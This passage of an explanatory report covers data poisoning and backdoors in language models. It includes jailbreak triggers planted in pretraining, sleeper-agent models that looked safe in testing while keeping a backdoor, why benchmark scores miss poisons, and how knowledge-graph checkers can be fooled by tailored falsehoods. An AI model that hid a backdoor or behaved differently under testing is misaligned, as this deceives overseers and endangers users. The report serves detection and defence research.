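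It is also unclear how far findings about harmless triggers apply to harmful ones. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026), Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues studied the Gaperon models' attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. They identified the ten heads that mattered most when a trigger changed the language and the ten that mattered most when a model continued French or German text. Between three and six heads appeared in both groups, depending on the model and language, so the triggers seem to work partly by activating an ability the model already has. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether a harmful backdoor would do the same. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), another study of the French trigger, cautions against extending its findings to triggers that produce harmful text.

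*Apertus* (2025) describes an experiment with a much smaller dose in another open model. The developers put 50 synthetic conversations with harmless planted behaviours into the pretraining data, twice each, and left them out of post-training. They wanted to find out whether such rare examples can influence a finished assistant.

### Safety benchmarks are a separate question

A safety benchmark without the trigger could not activate a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests. Published pretraining experiments have not shown that an attacker can plant such a backdoor during pretraining and have it survive the training that teaches the model to refuse, so it is uncertain whether this is possible.

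In Zhang and colleagues' fourth attack, each poisoned document contained a harmful question, a secret trigger and a harmful answer. After post-training, the team added the trigger to the requests in JailbreakBench, a safety benchmark, and used an automatic classifier to label the responses as safe or unsafe. The poisoned models were not consistently less safe than the clean ones. Ordinary safety training seems to have overwritten the backdoor.

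The trigger still often made the poisoned models incoherent, sometimes with hints of unsafe content. For example, when asked how to persuade a doctor to prescribe opioids illegally, a poisoned model rambled about supplying fake doctors' orders to health departments. Even a tester who ran the whole benchmark with the trigger would have seen nothing unusual in the safety score, although a person reading the responses would have noticed at once that something was wrong.

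One explanation, suggested by Zhang and colleagues, is that their models were too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request. A more capable model might have learned the behaviour properly. The style of the poison may also matter. Zhang and colleagues' documents demonstrated the behaviour in sample chats, whereas the more effective documents in Hu and colleagues' study stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change. With 32 tries per prompt, the file-path trigger had a success rate of 92.7% in the finished 4-billion-parameter agent when the poison was written as prose, and 3.2% when it was written as sample chats. Hu and colleagues did not try prose documents on refusals, so it is unknown whether such documents would make a jailbreak trigger last.

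This kind of backdoor is also expensive to study. Souly and colleagues note that a base model will continue a harmful prompt with harmful text anyway, because it has not yet learned to refuse. Researchers can therefore measure a jailbreak trigger only after both pretraining and safety training. The team chose gibberish and language switching because these show up during pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks in a single pretraining run, but also examined the model before any safety tuning. In an appendix, Souly and colleagues say that their pretraining attacks did not persist through later fine-tuning, although they do not regard this as a test of realistic post-training.

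The agents trained by Hu and colleagues come closest to the missing result. Their post-training included 15,096 examples of safe responses and 9,369 pairs of preferred and rejected answers about safety. The file-path backdoor, planted during pretraining, survived this almost unchanged and still made the agents do something harmful, with success rates of 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3% after DPO. But the team did not run a safety benchmark, and its tests used innocent requests to set up software. The safety examples taught the agents how to handle harmful requests, not how to avoid running a dangerous command during an innocent one.

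The clearest examples of models that refuse normally and misbehave on command come from fine-tuning. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term "sleeper agents" for models with hidden backdoors. They fine-tuned models to misbehave when given a trigger, for example by inserting security flaws into code. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) recounts that the backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (which rewards answers people prefer) and adversarial training (which finds prompts that cause bad behaviour and trains the model against it). In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in testing while the backdoor remained. The backdoors lasted better in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. However, Zhang and colleagues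 note that the whole attack took place after pretraining and used large amounts of malicious data.

Souly and colleagues tested refusals by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already refused harmful requests. Each poisoned example combined a harmful question and a trigger with a harmful answer. In an equal number of other examples, the harmful question had no trigger and the answer was a refusal. The resulting models complied when the trigger was present but still refused most harmful requests when it was absent or replaced by a similar string, so they would have passed a refusal benchmark. In this experiment, however, the attacker supplied the refusals as well as the poison. An attacker who poisons pretraining data would have to rely on the developer's safety training to produce the normal refusals without also removing the backdoor.

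Later training can remove even a backdoor planted by fine-tuning. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) inserted a jailbreak trigger during supervised fine-tuning and then applied DPO with clean data. Afterwards, the model's responses to harmful questions were about equally harmful with and without the trigger. Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, found that backdoors survived later training, so whether a backdoor survives probably depends on the model, how the attacker planted it and the training that followed.

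## Why do the scores barely move?

Because a benchmark score is an average, a poison can lower it only through the items it affects. Suppose that a share *s* of the test items touch the poison, and that accuracy on those items falls by *d*. On a test of *N* items, the model loses *s* × *N* × *d* correct answers. Dividing by *N* gives

fall in score = *s* × *d*

so a poison that completely reverses a model's answers on a narrow subject can leave the average almost unchanged.

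MedQA, one of the exams on which Alber and colleagues found no difference between poisoned and clean models, has 1,273 questions. If a clean model answers 30% of them correctly and the poison affects 1% of the exam, or about 13 questions, the clean model gets about four of those 13 right. If the poisoned model misses all four, its score falls by 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.3 percentage points.

Sampling noise is much larger than that. A different set of 1,273 questions from the same exams would have produced a slightly different score. The standard error of a score *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*), which is 1.28 points here, and the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is √2 times as large, or 1.82 points. By convention, a difference is statistically significant at the 95% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.6 points. Each question the poison ruins lowers the expected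 number of correct answers by 0.30, so to produce a difference that large, the poison would have to ruin 0.036/0.30, or about 12% of the exam, which is roughly 150 questions.

A poison that lowers the true score by 3.6 points would still go undetected about half the time, because chance would push the measured drop below 3.6 points as often as above it. For a tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the poison, the true drop would have to be 5.1 points, which requires the poison to affect 17% of the exam. This 17% is based on the model answering every affected question wrong. If the poison only made the model guess among four options, accuracy on the affected questions would fall from 30% to 25%, and the poison would have to affect 71% of the exam to lower the score by 3.6 points.

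Poisoning is easier to detect in a stronger model, which has more correct answers to lose, and with a longer test, which gives less noisy scores. The table shows how much each factor helps, first using MedQA alone and then using all five medical benchmarks from the same study.

| Questions | Clean model's accuracy | Smallest difference that stands out | Share of the test the poison must ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
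| 1,273 | 30% | 3.6 points | 12% |
| 1,273 | 80% | 3.1 points | 3.9% |
| 6,493 | 30% | 1.6 points | 5.3% |
| 6,493 | 80% | 1.4 points | 1.7% |

For the 30% model, a fall of 0.3 points would be detectable only on a test of about 180,000 questions. These are also best-case figures. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis that found typical evaluation software underestimates standard errors by 40–60%.

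An average score can hide poisoning even when every question is about a poisoned fact. Churina and colleagues found that when 10% of their training statements were false, answers about some facts flipped, but the average masked this because most answers did not.

### What a clean twin adds

The calculation above treats the two scores as if the models had answered different questions. A developer with a clean twin can give both models the same questions and compare their answers one by one. Let *b* be the number of questions that only the clean model gets right, and *c* the number that only the poisoned model gets right. The difference in scores is (*b* − *c*)/*N*, and its standard error is roughly √(*b* + *c*)/*N*. Questions that both models get right or both get wrong add no noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of benchmarks, recommends this paired comparison.

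In the ideal case, the twins agree on everything except the questions the poison ruins. If there were no real difference between them, each changed answer would be equally likely to favour either model. Six changes in the same direction would happen by chance only about 3% of the time, so six lost answers would be detectable. At 30% accuracy, the poison would have to touch 20 questions to cause six losses, which is 1.6% of the exam instead of 12%.

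Real twin models disagree much more than that, because even two clean models get different questions right when they are trained with different random seeds, which set things like the starting weights and the order of the data. If their marks differed on 20% of MedQA, the threshold would go back up to about 2.5 points, or 8% of the exam. Even a statistically significant difference would show only that these two models differ, and two clean models may also differ significantly.

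Several studies have measured how much repeated training runs differ:

- *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a model with 1.6 billion parameters that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data from the same source. The scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, were 64.8%, 63.1% and 63.4%.
- *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) pretrained a model with three seeds. Its average over several tasks varied by 0.5 points, and its score on a grammar test varied by 1.6.
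- *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning run with different seeds and tested the results on 1,000 items. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. Fine-tuning may be less stable than pretraining, so this figure may not carry over.

A developer could average out these differences by training many models. The CommonsenseQA scores have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, so detecting a 0.3-point fall would take around 70 clean and 70 poisoned models. That estimate is rough because it rests on only three runs, but the true number of models needed would have to be far smaller before anyone could afford to train them. Hu and colleagues trained each clean baseline only once, so their results do not show how much clean models differ.

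Averaging over many benchmarks doesn't solve this. In the experiment that included CommonsenseQA, the average over ten tasks had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, about a ninth of the variation on CommonsenseQA alone. But a poison that affects one of the ten tasks moves the average by a tenth of the change in that task's score, so averaging makes it no easier to detect.

### Why a larger test does not find a trigger

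For triggered poison, *s* is practically zero because no test item contains the trigger. The expected fall in the score is therefore zero, however large *d* is. A longer test reduces the noise in the score but doesn't change the expected fall.

A benchmark is unlikely to contain the right trigger by accident because there are so many possible triggers. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible strings of three tokens. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take almost 4,000 years. If the 14,042 questions in MMLU average 100 tokens each, they contain about 1.4 million three-token sequences. The chance that a randomly chosen trigger is among them is about 1 in 90 million, and lower still if the trigger is gibberish that nobody would write in an exam question. Even if one question did contain it, the score would change by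 at most about 0.007 percentage points.

An attacker may choose a predictable trigger instead of a random one, which makes it easier to find. Hu and colleagues used a rare-string trigger made of one East Asian full stop repeated ten times. A tester who tried every token repeated ten times would need only about 50,000 attempts. But the tester would first have to think of trying repeated tokens, and a fixed benchmark does not include such tests.

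### Harm that does not count towards the score

Some poisons affect what a model writes without affecting its benchmark score. Multiple-choice scoring ignores free-form text, which is where people found the harm done by Alber and colleagues' poison. A multiple-choice question about the dose of Veltramine, for example, would not show whether a model claims the drug is safe in pregnancy.

The scoring also discards changes too small to alter the model's choice. Suppose the clean model gives the correct answer a probability of 70% and the attacker's false answer 10%. If poisoning changes these to 40% and 30%, the model still gets the question right, although it would give the false answer much more often when generating text with some randomness. Churina and colleagues therefore measured the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the logarithm of the false answer's. In this example,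 that difference falls from 1.95 to 0.29, while the benchmark score for the question stays at 1.

The form of the question matters too. Before poisoning, one of their models correctly said that hockey players hit a puck. Afterwards, it answered "ball" to both a direct question and a true-or-false question. When asked for a yes or no, or for an answer in a structured data format, it often gave a rambling response instead. A tester who used only those formats could have mistaken a planted belief for poor instruction-following.

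Safety benchmarks have a different gap because they test for refusals and toxic text. A model can give a polite, confident and false answer to "Is Veltramine safe in pregnancy?" without being abusive or answering a question it should have refused. Alber and colleagues suggest that many safeguards rely too heavily on "red flag" cues such as forbidden words, whereas medical harm can be more subtle. They did not test this hypothesis, but it fits Churina and colleagues' finding that scores on alignment benchmarks stayed largely intact in models that had learned false facts.

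Finally, a company that buys or downloads a model usually has no clean twin to compare it with. It sees one score, perhaps 76%, and cannot know that the model would have scored 80% without the poison. A rival's model is no substitute for the twin, because the two models differ in size, data and training method. An earlier version of the same model is not a reliable baseline either, because further training on true statements can also lower a score, as it did for Tian and Rizoiu's clean twin.

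### When poison does show

Enough poison does make a model measurably worse on clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on web text. They added imitation chats in which a trigger led to gibberish or to a switch into French. Each poisoned model had a clean twin. The team then measured perplexity on ordinary text that neither model had seen, and calculated the relative increase:

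Δ = (perplexity of poisoned model / perplexity of clean model) − 1

The increase approximately followed a power law, Δ ≈ *C* × ε*ᵃ*, where ε is the poisoning rate and *C* and *a* depend on the model and how long it has trained. Halder and colleagues deliberately used higher poisoning rates than earlier attack studies, including the 0.1% used by Zhang and colleagues, so the visible damage comes from rates above 0.1%. Backdoors can work at rates at least 200 times lower. Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model still ran the attacker's command on some triggered prompts when poison made up only 0.0005% of the training data.

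The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoning rate falls. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% poison raises perplexity by 2%. The table shows what the power law would then predict for 0.001% poison.

| Exponent *a* | Predicted rise in perplexity at 0.001% poison |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.002% |
| 2 | 0.000002% |

If training on clean text has reached the lowest possible loss, adding a small amount of poison, ε, should raise the loss in proportion to ε². The model is like a ball at the bottom of a smooth valley. The poison moves it sideways by a distance proportional to ε, and height near the bottom increases with the square of that distance. Halder and colleagues proved this for smooth losses, but the exponents for their trained models were not whole numbers, so some part of the argument must fail for real training.

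Halder and colleagues propose that some of what a model learns depends on rare examples, and that training stops before the model has learned all of it. They worked this out exactly for a form of linear regression, which is much simpler than a language model. When plenty of clean examples affect every parameter, they outweigh the poison, and the damage fades quickly as the poisoning rate falls. When only a few examples affect some parameters, one poisoned example can dominate, and the damage fades more slowly. With one setting of the system, the power-law exponent is 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. They caution that the power law they measured in language models may not hold at very low poisoning rates, so nobody can yet use it to calculate the damage from 250 documents.

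Another estimate also suggests very little damage. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) treats corruption as a reduction in the effective amount of data. When labels are flipped at random, the effective amount is roughly the actual amount multiplied by the square of the fraction that is clean. At 1% corruption, 100 billion tokens would be equivalent to about 98 billion clean ones, and at 0.001%, to 99.998 billion. This is only a rough guide because a backdoor is not random noise, but no benchmark could detect the loss of 0.002% of the training data.

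Using perplexity to detect poisoning also requires an otherwise identical model trained on clean data, which a buyer lacks, and the comparison would not show what the poison does. A developer who trains both models could use it to detect that a data source is heavily contaminated.

### Would broader benchmarks help?

Adding subjects to a benchmark can help it cover the poisoned one, but averaging them all into a single score makes *s* smaller. A poison that affects 10% of the questions on a medical test affects only 0.18% of those on a test with 57 equally large subjects, of which medicine is one.

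Reporting each subject separately avoids that dilution but brings back the noise. MMLU's 57 subjects have about 246 questions each. For a model that answers 70% correctly, two scores on one subject would have to differ by about eight points to be statistically significant. Across all the subjects, about three differences would pass that threshold by chance even if both models were clean. Correcting for the number of comparisons raises the threshold to about 14 points. If two of the 246 questions concerned Veltramine, the poison could lower the subject score by only about 0.6 points. Pairing the answers would help, as it did with MedQA. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 questions from 14 subjects and found that claims about which model was better were reliable only with both pairing and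 a correction for multiple comparisons.

Rewording questions is an easy way to enlarge a test, but the answers to ten versions of one question are not ten independent pieces of evidence. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing benchmark results, notes that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated answers to the same question.

A broad test helps against topic poison if it includes direct questions about the poisoned topic and someone looks at those answers separately. But it is difficult to cover every topic an attacker might choose. The medical database that Alber and colleagues used to check their models' output contains 416,302 facts about 21,706 concepts, after removing synonyms. With one question per fact, a test of medicine alone would be 30 times the size of MMLU.

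A model that answered 90% of those questions correctly would still get about 41,600 wrong without any poisoning. If an attacker had planted 50 falsehoods, a reviewer would find roughly one of them in every 830 wrong answers, and it would be marked wrong just like any other error.

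## Can checking answers against a knowledge graph catch planted falsehoods?

A developer can automatically check what a model writes without preparing a test question for every medical fact. Alber and colleagues built a screen that compares a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triplets of origin, relationship and target. It caught 91.9% of the harmful passages in their test, so this kind of check can find planted falsehoods that benchmarks miss. But the published results imply that it also flagged more than half of the harmless passages, so most of its warnings would be false in ordinary use.

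### How the screen checks a sentence

Suppose a model writes "Aspirin treats haemorrhagic stroke." This is dangerous because a haemorrhagic stroke is bleeding in or around the brain, and aspirin makes blood less able to clot. The screen handles the sentence in four steps:

1. GPT-4 extracts the claim as a triplet: aspirin / treats / haemorrhagic stroke. Its instructions tell it to leave out vague terms such as "a medication" and to prefer a few reliable triplets to many doubtful ones.
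2. An embedding model finds the closest entries in the graph. It turns each phrase into a list of 768 numbers, and phrases with similar meanings get similar lists. It can therefore match "treats" to the graph's "may treat", or "lung cancer" to "lung carcinoma". If the graph contains an exact match, the program discards the looser ones.
3. The program looks for aspirin / may treat / haemorrhagic stroke. The graph has no such triplet, so the program judges the claim false.
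4. spaCy, a language-processing library, looks for negation in the relationship. There is none here, so the verdict stands and the program flags the claim.

The graph, BIOS, contains concepts and relationships that software extracted from PubMed papers and abstracts. Alber and colleagues cut its millions of entries to 416,302 triplets by removing synonyms, and relied on the embedding model to recognise alternative names.

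Negated claims need a separate step because a graph like this contains almost only positive links. The team found that embedding models tended to match "does not treat" to "may treat", so the program would have mistaken a correct warning about aspirin for the dangerous claim. It now looks up the positive version of a negated claim and reverses the result, which gives four possible outcomes.

| Claim | Link is in the graph | Link is missing |
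|---|---|---|
| "The drug treats the disease" | Accepted | Flagged |
| "The drug does not treat the disease" | Flagged | Accepted |

The bottom right cell shows a weakness. Suppose a poisoned model writes that Veltramine does not cause birth defects. The program flags the sentence if the graph records that Veltramine may cause them, but otherwise accepts it as true. This case is realistic because falsehoods that play down side effects were among those the team asked GPT-3.5-turbo to write for the poison.

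The claim "Veltramine is safe in pregnancy" is even harder to check. The relationships the team describes include "may treat", "may cause" and "contraindication", but none that means "is safe in", so the embedding model would have to pick the nearest one. If it picked "contraindication", the program would match the false claim to a correct warning in the graph and accept the claim as true.

### What the screen caught

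The team tested the screen on single triplets and on whole passages. For triplets, recall (the share of harmful items that the screen flagged) was 81.3% and precision (the share of flagged items that were harmful) was 79.7%. For passages, recall was 91.9%, precision was 80.3% and accuracy (the share of all passages classified correctly) was 78.1%. According to Hackaday's *examining the vulnerability of large language models to data poisoning* (2025), the test used 1,000 random passages.

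The team also reports an F1 score of 85.7% for passages. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

To find out where the errors came from, the team tested the screen on an easier task, using triplets from the graph as true claims and shuffling their parts to make false ones. The screen was 99.4% accurate on 100,000 of these, so the lookup works almost perfectly when claims are already written as triplets in the graph's vocabulary. Most of the errors on real text must come from extracting the claims, matching their wording, or gaps in the graph.

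Better extraction seems to help. In a version labelled "manual", in which people presumably extracted the triplets instead of GPT-4, passage accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.5%, while recall rose only from 91.9% to 93.0%.

### How many harmless passages it flagged

The headline figures do not include the false-positive rate, the share of harmless passages that the screen flagged. The estimates below are calculated from the published figures and are not results from the study. Because the published figures are rounded, the estimates could be off by about a point.

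Let *h* be the share of the test passages that were harmful. The screen missed (1 − *R*) × *h* of the passages. It correctly flagged *R* × *h*, and since these were a share *P* of all its flags, the false alarms must have been *R* × *h* × (1 − *P*)/*P*. The misses and the false alarms together are all the errors, so

1 − accuracy = *h* × [(1 − *R*) + *R*(1 − *P*)/*P*]

0.219 = *h* × (0.081 + 0.225)

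This gives *h* = 0.71, so about 71% of the test passages were harmful. False alarms made up 16% of all passages, and 29% of passages were harmless, so the screen flagged about 56% of the harmless ones.

This reading depends on "positive" meaning harmful in the study's figures, as it does in the supplement. The supplement also provides a way to check the method. Alber and colleagues say another graph, UMLS, recognised only about 11% of the true, harmless relationships. The same calculation on the UMLS triplet results gives 10%.

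A high F1 is easy to get on this test because so many of the passages are harmful. A program that flagged every passage would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 71% and an F1 of 83%, less than three points below the screen's. On single triplets, it would beat the screen, with an F1 of 82% against 80.5%. The next table compares the main version with some alternatives the team tried. The last column and the bottom row are calculated.

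| Version | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 91.9% | 80.3% | 85.7% | 56% |
| Embeddings trained on hospital notes | 92.8% | 74.3% | 82.5% | 80% |
| General-purpose embeddings | 92.8% | 73.6% | 82.1% | 83% |
| UMLS instead of BIOS | 94.5% | 72.1% | 81.8% | 92% |
| Flag every passage | 100% | 71% | 83% | 100% |

All three alternatives have higher recall than the main version, but a lower F1 than flagging everything. UMLS, maintained by the US National Institutes of Health, links synonyms from more than 200 medical vocabularies, but the team found that it had too few other relationships. It had no path, for example, from appendicitis to appendectomy, the operation that treats it. The screen therefore flagged nearly everything, harmful or not.

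The algorithm's individual parts involve a similar trade-off. Handling negation cut the implied false-positive rate for triplets from 44% to 37%. Preferring exact matches then raised recall from 74% to 81%, but it also raised that rate to 48%. The team also wrote a list of relationships that exclude each other, such as "may treat" and "contraindication". The list improved F1 by only 0.1 points, and the team left it out of the final version because such lists would be impractical for larger graphs.

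The false alarms matter more when harmful passages are rare, as they usually would be. If 5% of a model's passages were harmful, then out of 1,000 passages the screen would catch 46 of the 50 harmful ones and wrongly flag 536 of the 950 harmless ones. Of its 582 flags, 46, or 8%, would be right. The following table repeats this calculation for other rates of harm. The manual version has an implied false-positive rate of 22%, but it was tested on a different mix of passages, about 50% of them harmful instead of 71%.

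| Harmful passages | Correct flags, GPT-4 extraction | Correct flags, manual extraction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 5% | 8% | 18% |
| 1% | 2% | 4% |

Even at these rates, the screen would reduce the share of harmful passages from 5% to about 1% in the 5% example, since only four of the 418 passages it accepted would be harmful. A hospital could get this benefit by using only the accepted passages, but it would have to discard 58% of what the model wrote.

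Longer harmless answers would probably be flagged by mistake more often. The test passages were completions of short openings, and many may have contained only one or two claims. If one failed triplet is enough to flag an answer, and errors on different triplets are independent, an answer with five harmless triplets would be flagged about 96% of the time.

### Could the flags expose a poisoned model?

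A developer who only wants to know whether the model is poisoned can compare how often the screen flags the model's answers with how often it flags those of a clean twin. However, false alarms make the difference small.

Each extra percentage point of harmful passages raises the share of flagged passages by only about 0.35 points (the recall of 92% minus the false-positive rate of 56%). At the lowest poisoning rate, Alber and colleagues measured a 4.8-point increase in harmful content. That would raise the share of flagged passages by about 1.7 points, perhaps from 58% to 60%. An 80% chance of detecting this difference would require around 13,000 passages from each model. A developer who has an unpoisoned version of the model for comparison could feasibly generate and check that many.

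Counting flags separately for each drug or disease would show a narrow poison more clearly. If the screen flagged most of what a model wrote about Veltramine, a pharmacist could look into it. But the screen would also flag many true statements about any drug the graph covers poorly.

NYU Langone argues that the screen is practical. It needs only a model's output, so it works with any model, including one whose weights are secret. It can also show which claim failed and what it looked for in the graph. NYU Langone also describes it as fast enough for near-real-time use and easy to run on consumer-grade hardware. That is plausible for the lookup, since the embedding model has only 110 million parameters. But the main experiments extracted the triplets with GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's servers. Running the whole screen on consumer hardware would need a smaller extractor, and the results with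 manual extraction suggest that extraction quality matters.

### What the screen cannot see

The screen checks only what the model writes, so it can't catch the falsehood about Veltramine unless someone asks about the drug. Running the screen on every answer to users partly solves this, because users will ask about drugs that a tester would not think of. But it would then find the falsehood only when a user was about to read it.

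Many kinds of poison also produce output that a knowledge graph can't check. A preference for HP printers over Epson is an opinion, and a malicious computer command is not a medical relationship. If a secret trigger makes a model write gibberish, GPT-4 should find no medical claims in it and, as instructed, return an empty list, so the screen would raise no alarm. The screen could catch medical falsehoods caused by a trigger, but only if somebody used the trigger.

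Simple triplets also leave out doses, thresholds and exceptions. "Give 50 milligrams" and "give 500 milligrams" can both reduce to the same true statement, that the drug may treat the disease, so an attacker could change only the dose and leave every triplet correct.

A model that states a fact correctly may still fail to use it correctly. Tian and Rizoiu tested this with a game in which a model trained on false capital cities answered seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country's capital was among four named cities. A fixed rule then used the answers to choose one of eight cities. After training on 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct tests. Yet those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the planted one. A comparison of two clean models found only about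 three such switches in the same cases. A program that checked only the direct answers would have passed all 15 cases.

The graph itself can also contain planted falsehoods, because its contents come from published papers. Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (2024), built a medical graph from 3,818,528 papers and tested whether one fake abstract could make a chosen drug look relevant to a chosen disease. For 71.3% of drug–disease pairs, a single abstract moved the drug from the top 1,000 candidates into the top ten. Rare and new drugs were easier to promote, and a graph built from preprints was more vulnerable than one built from peer-reviewed papers.

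The researchers measured rankings, but the screen by Alber and colleagues checks for particular links, so whether the fake text adds a link at all matters more. In a simpler test with 2,000 unconnected drug–disease pairs, Yang, Xu and colleagues found that one altered abstract could connect at least 30% of them. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) found that small changes to source text can badly damage the graphs that software builds from it. Neither study attacked BIOS. Getting a fake paper into PubMed is also harder than posting a web comment, so an attacker who had to poison both the training data and the graph would have more work.

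### Separating false claims from unknown ones

Many of the false alarms may occur because the checker treats every claim missing from the graph as false. Several later checkers avoid this, but some of them then leave claims about obscure subjects unchecked.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker called FAITH. It also extracts triplets with a language model, GPT-4o, but if it cannot match a drug or disease to the graph, it labels the claim "unverifiable" and leaves it out of the score. FAITH therefore avoids penalizing true claims about drugs too new to be in the graph, but it would also miss a planted falsehood about any drug the graph lacks.

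For the remaining claims, FAITH doesn't require a direct link. It finds the shortest chain of links between the two concepts and compares the relationships along the chain with the one in the claim. If the chain has *m* links with relationships *r*₁ to *r*ₘ, and the claim's relationship is *r*, the similarity is

*S* = [cos(*r*₁, *r*) + … + cos(*r*ₘ, *r*)] / *m*

Here cos is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The final score also depends on how general the concepts along the chain are and how often the relationships occur together. It ranges from −1 (contradiction) to 1 (strong support).

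Chains of relationships may explain why UMLS worked for FAITH after failing for Alber and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues used a 2025 edition with more than 23 million relationships among 3.4 million concepts. But a chain can also make a false claim look plausible. For example, aspirin helps prevent strokes caused by clots, which are related to strokes caused by bleeding, so a short chain could connect aspirin to the wrong kind of stroke.

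Zhou and colleagues asked 20 British clinicians to rate answers to 16 medical questions. FAITH's scores correlated with their ratings at 0.696, higher than any other automatic measure tested. It was worse at finding the specific mistake. When clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified it with a precision of 65% and a recall of 59%, although that claim was among the five it scored lowest 83.6% of the time. Its performance also fell when the team deleted 20% of the graph's concepts or added 20% more links at random. A reviewer could use these scores to decide which claims to read first, but would still need to read a claim before clearing it.

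González, Boldsen and Hangelbroek (2025), in *TripleCheck*, give unknown claims their own label. Their program looks for each triplet both in the documents an assistant retrieved and in a private graph belonging to the drug company Novo Nordisk, then marks it as supported, unsupported or contradicted. On SciFact, a set of human-labelled scientific claims, it reached an F1 of 0.70. About 10% of the claims that SciFact listed as unsupported or contradicted had support in the graph. One was the well-known fact that vitamin B12 deficiency raises blood levels of the amino acid homocysteine. The supplied abstract didn't mention this, so a checker that allowed only "true" or "false" would have counted it as an error.

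*Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) uses four labels: supported, refuted, no evidence, and ambiguous, which means that the retrieved sources disagree. *MedRAGChecker* (2026) checks claims against both a knowledge graph and retrieved text, and separately reports how many claims linking drugs to diseases or side effects are contradicted. A separate count like this would help someone looking for the Veltramine poison, because an average over all claims could hide dangerous errors among harmless ones.

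Some checkers save effort by examining only some claims. *MedFact* (2025), a Chinese data set built from 1,500 medical questions, selects claims partly by their popularity and public interest. That makes sense for ordinary misinformation, but an attacker could avoid detection by planting falsehoods about an obscure drug.

### Checking against documents instead of a graph

Documents contain the doses and exceptions that triplets leave out, so a checker that reads documents can catch finer errors. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), such a checker accepted 14,274 claims. Experts who did not know its verdicts reviewed 100 of these claims and found five wrong. The estimated error rate for all accepted claims was lower, at 3.2% (plausible range 0.7% to 6.7%), because the sample deliberately included disputed claims.

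None of the five errors was a fabrication. For example, two answers gave a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170, and another presented a recommendation as stronger than it was. An attacker could plant changes just as small. A second automatic judge rejected three of the five. Among accepted claims, 27.3% of those the judges disagreed on were wrong, compared with 2.2% of those chosen at random. Having a human review the disagreements would therefore be a good use of limited time.

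This approach depends on trustworthy documents. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2026), in *HealthContradict*, gave language models health questions along with documents that supported either the right or the wrong answer. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly without a document, 97.5% with a correct one and 64.5% with an incorrect one. Meditron3-8B, a medical model, fell from 82.4% without a document to 60.8% with an incorrect one. These models were answering questions, but a language model used to check claims could be misled in the same way. If it searched the open web for evidence about Veltramine, it might find the pages that the attacker wrote to poison the training data. Official guidelines would be a safer source.

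### Has anyone repeated the test on poisoned models?

None of these later projects appears to have tested its checker on a model with poisoned training data. Zhou and colleagues cite the medical poisoning study as a reason not to rely on language models as judges, but they tested FAITH on five ordinary models. González and colleagues used published scientific claims. Outside medicine, *KG-Guard* (2026) trained a small classifier to detect wrong answers to questions about a knowledge graph. The classifier achieved F1 scores of 82.0 to 87.4 on three benchmarks, but it was also aimed at ordinary errors.

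The closest recent work, *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge* (2026), put misleading material, such as outdated guidelines and reversed drug warnings, into the evidence that a model retrieved. It also planted errors in the written reasoning given to the model. Each poisoned question had a clean counterpart, so the researchers could separate the effect of the poison from the difficulty of the question. The study tested whether false information in a prompt can mislead a model, not whether a checker can find falsehoods that the model learned in training.

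Results on ordinary errors may still partly carry over, because a lookup does not depend on why a model made a false claim. But nobody chooses ordinary errors to get past the checker, while an attacker with a copy of the graph could test falsehoods in advance and plant only those the checker accepts, such as the denial of a side effect that the graph does not list.

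## Can questions on chosen topics find a poison nobody has described?

A fact-checker can judge only the answers it receives, so somebody still has to decide what to ask the model. An auditor who suspects a particular claim can test it with a few dozen questions, but one with no suspicion has to cover thousands of topics or guess the right one. When researchers had an automated auditor look for hidden behaviours in models only by chatting with them, it identified the behaviour about a third of the time.

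### When the auditor already suspects a claim

NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, regularly tests chatbots on false claims that are already circulating. Its analysts draw on a database of hundreds of such claims and write prompts in the voice of, say, a voter or a worried parent (Sadeghi, 2025, *AI and Data Voids*).

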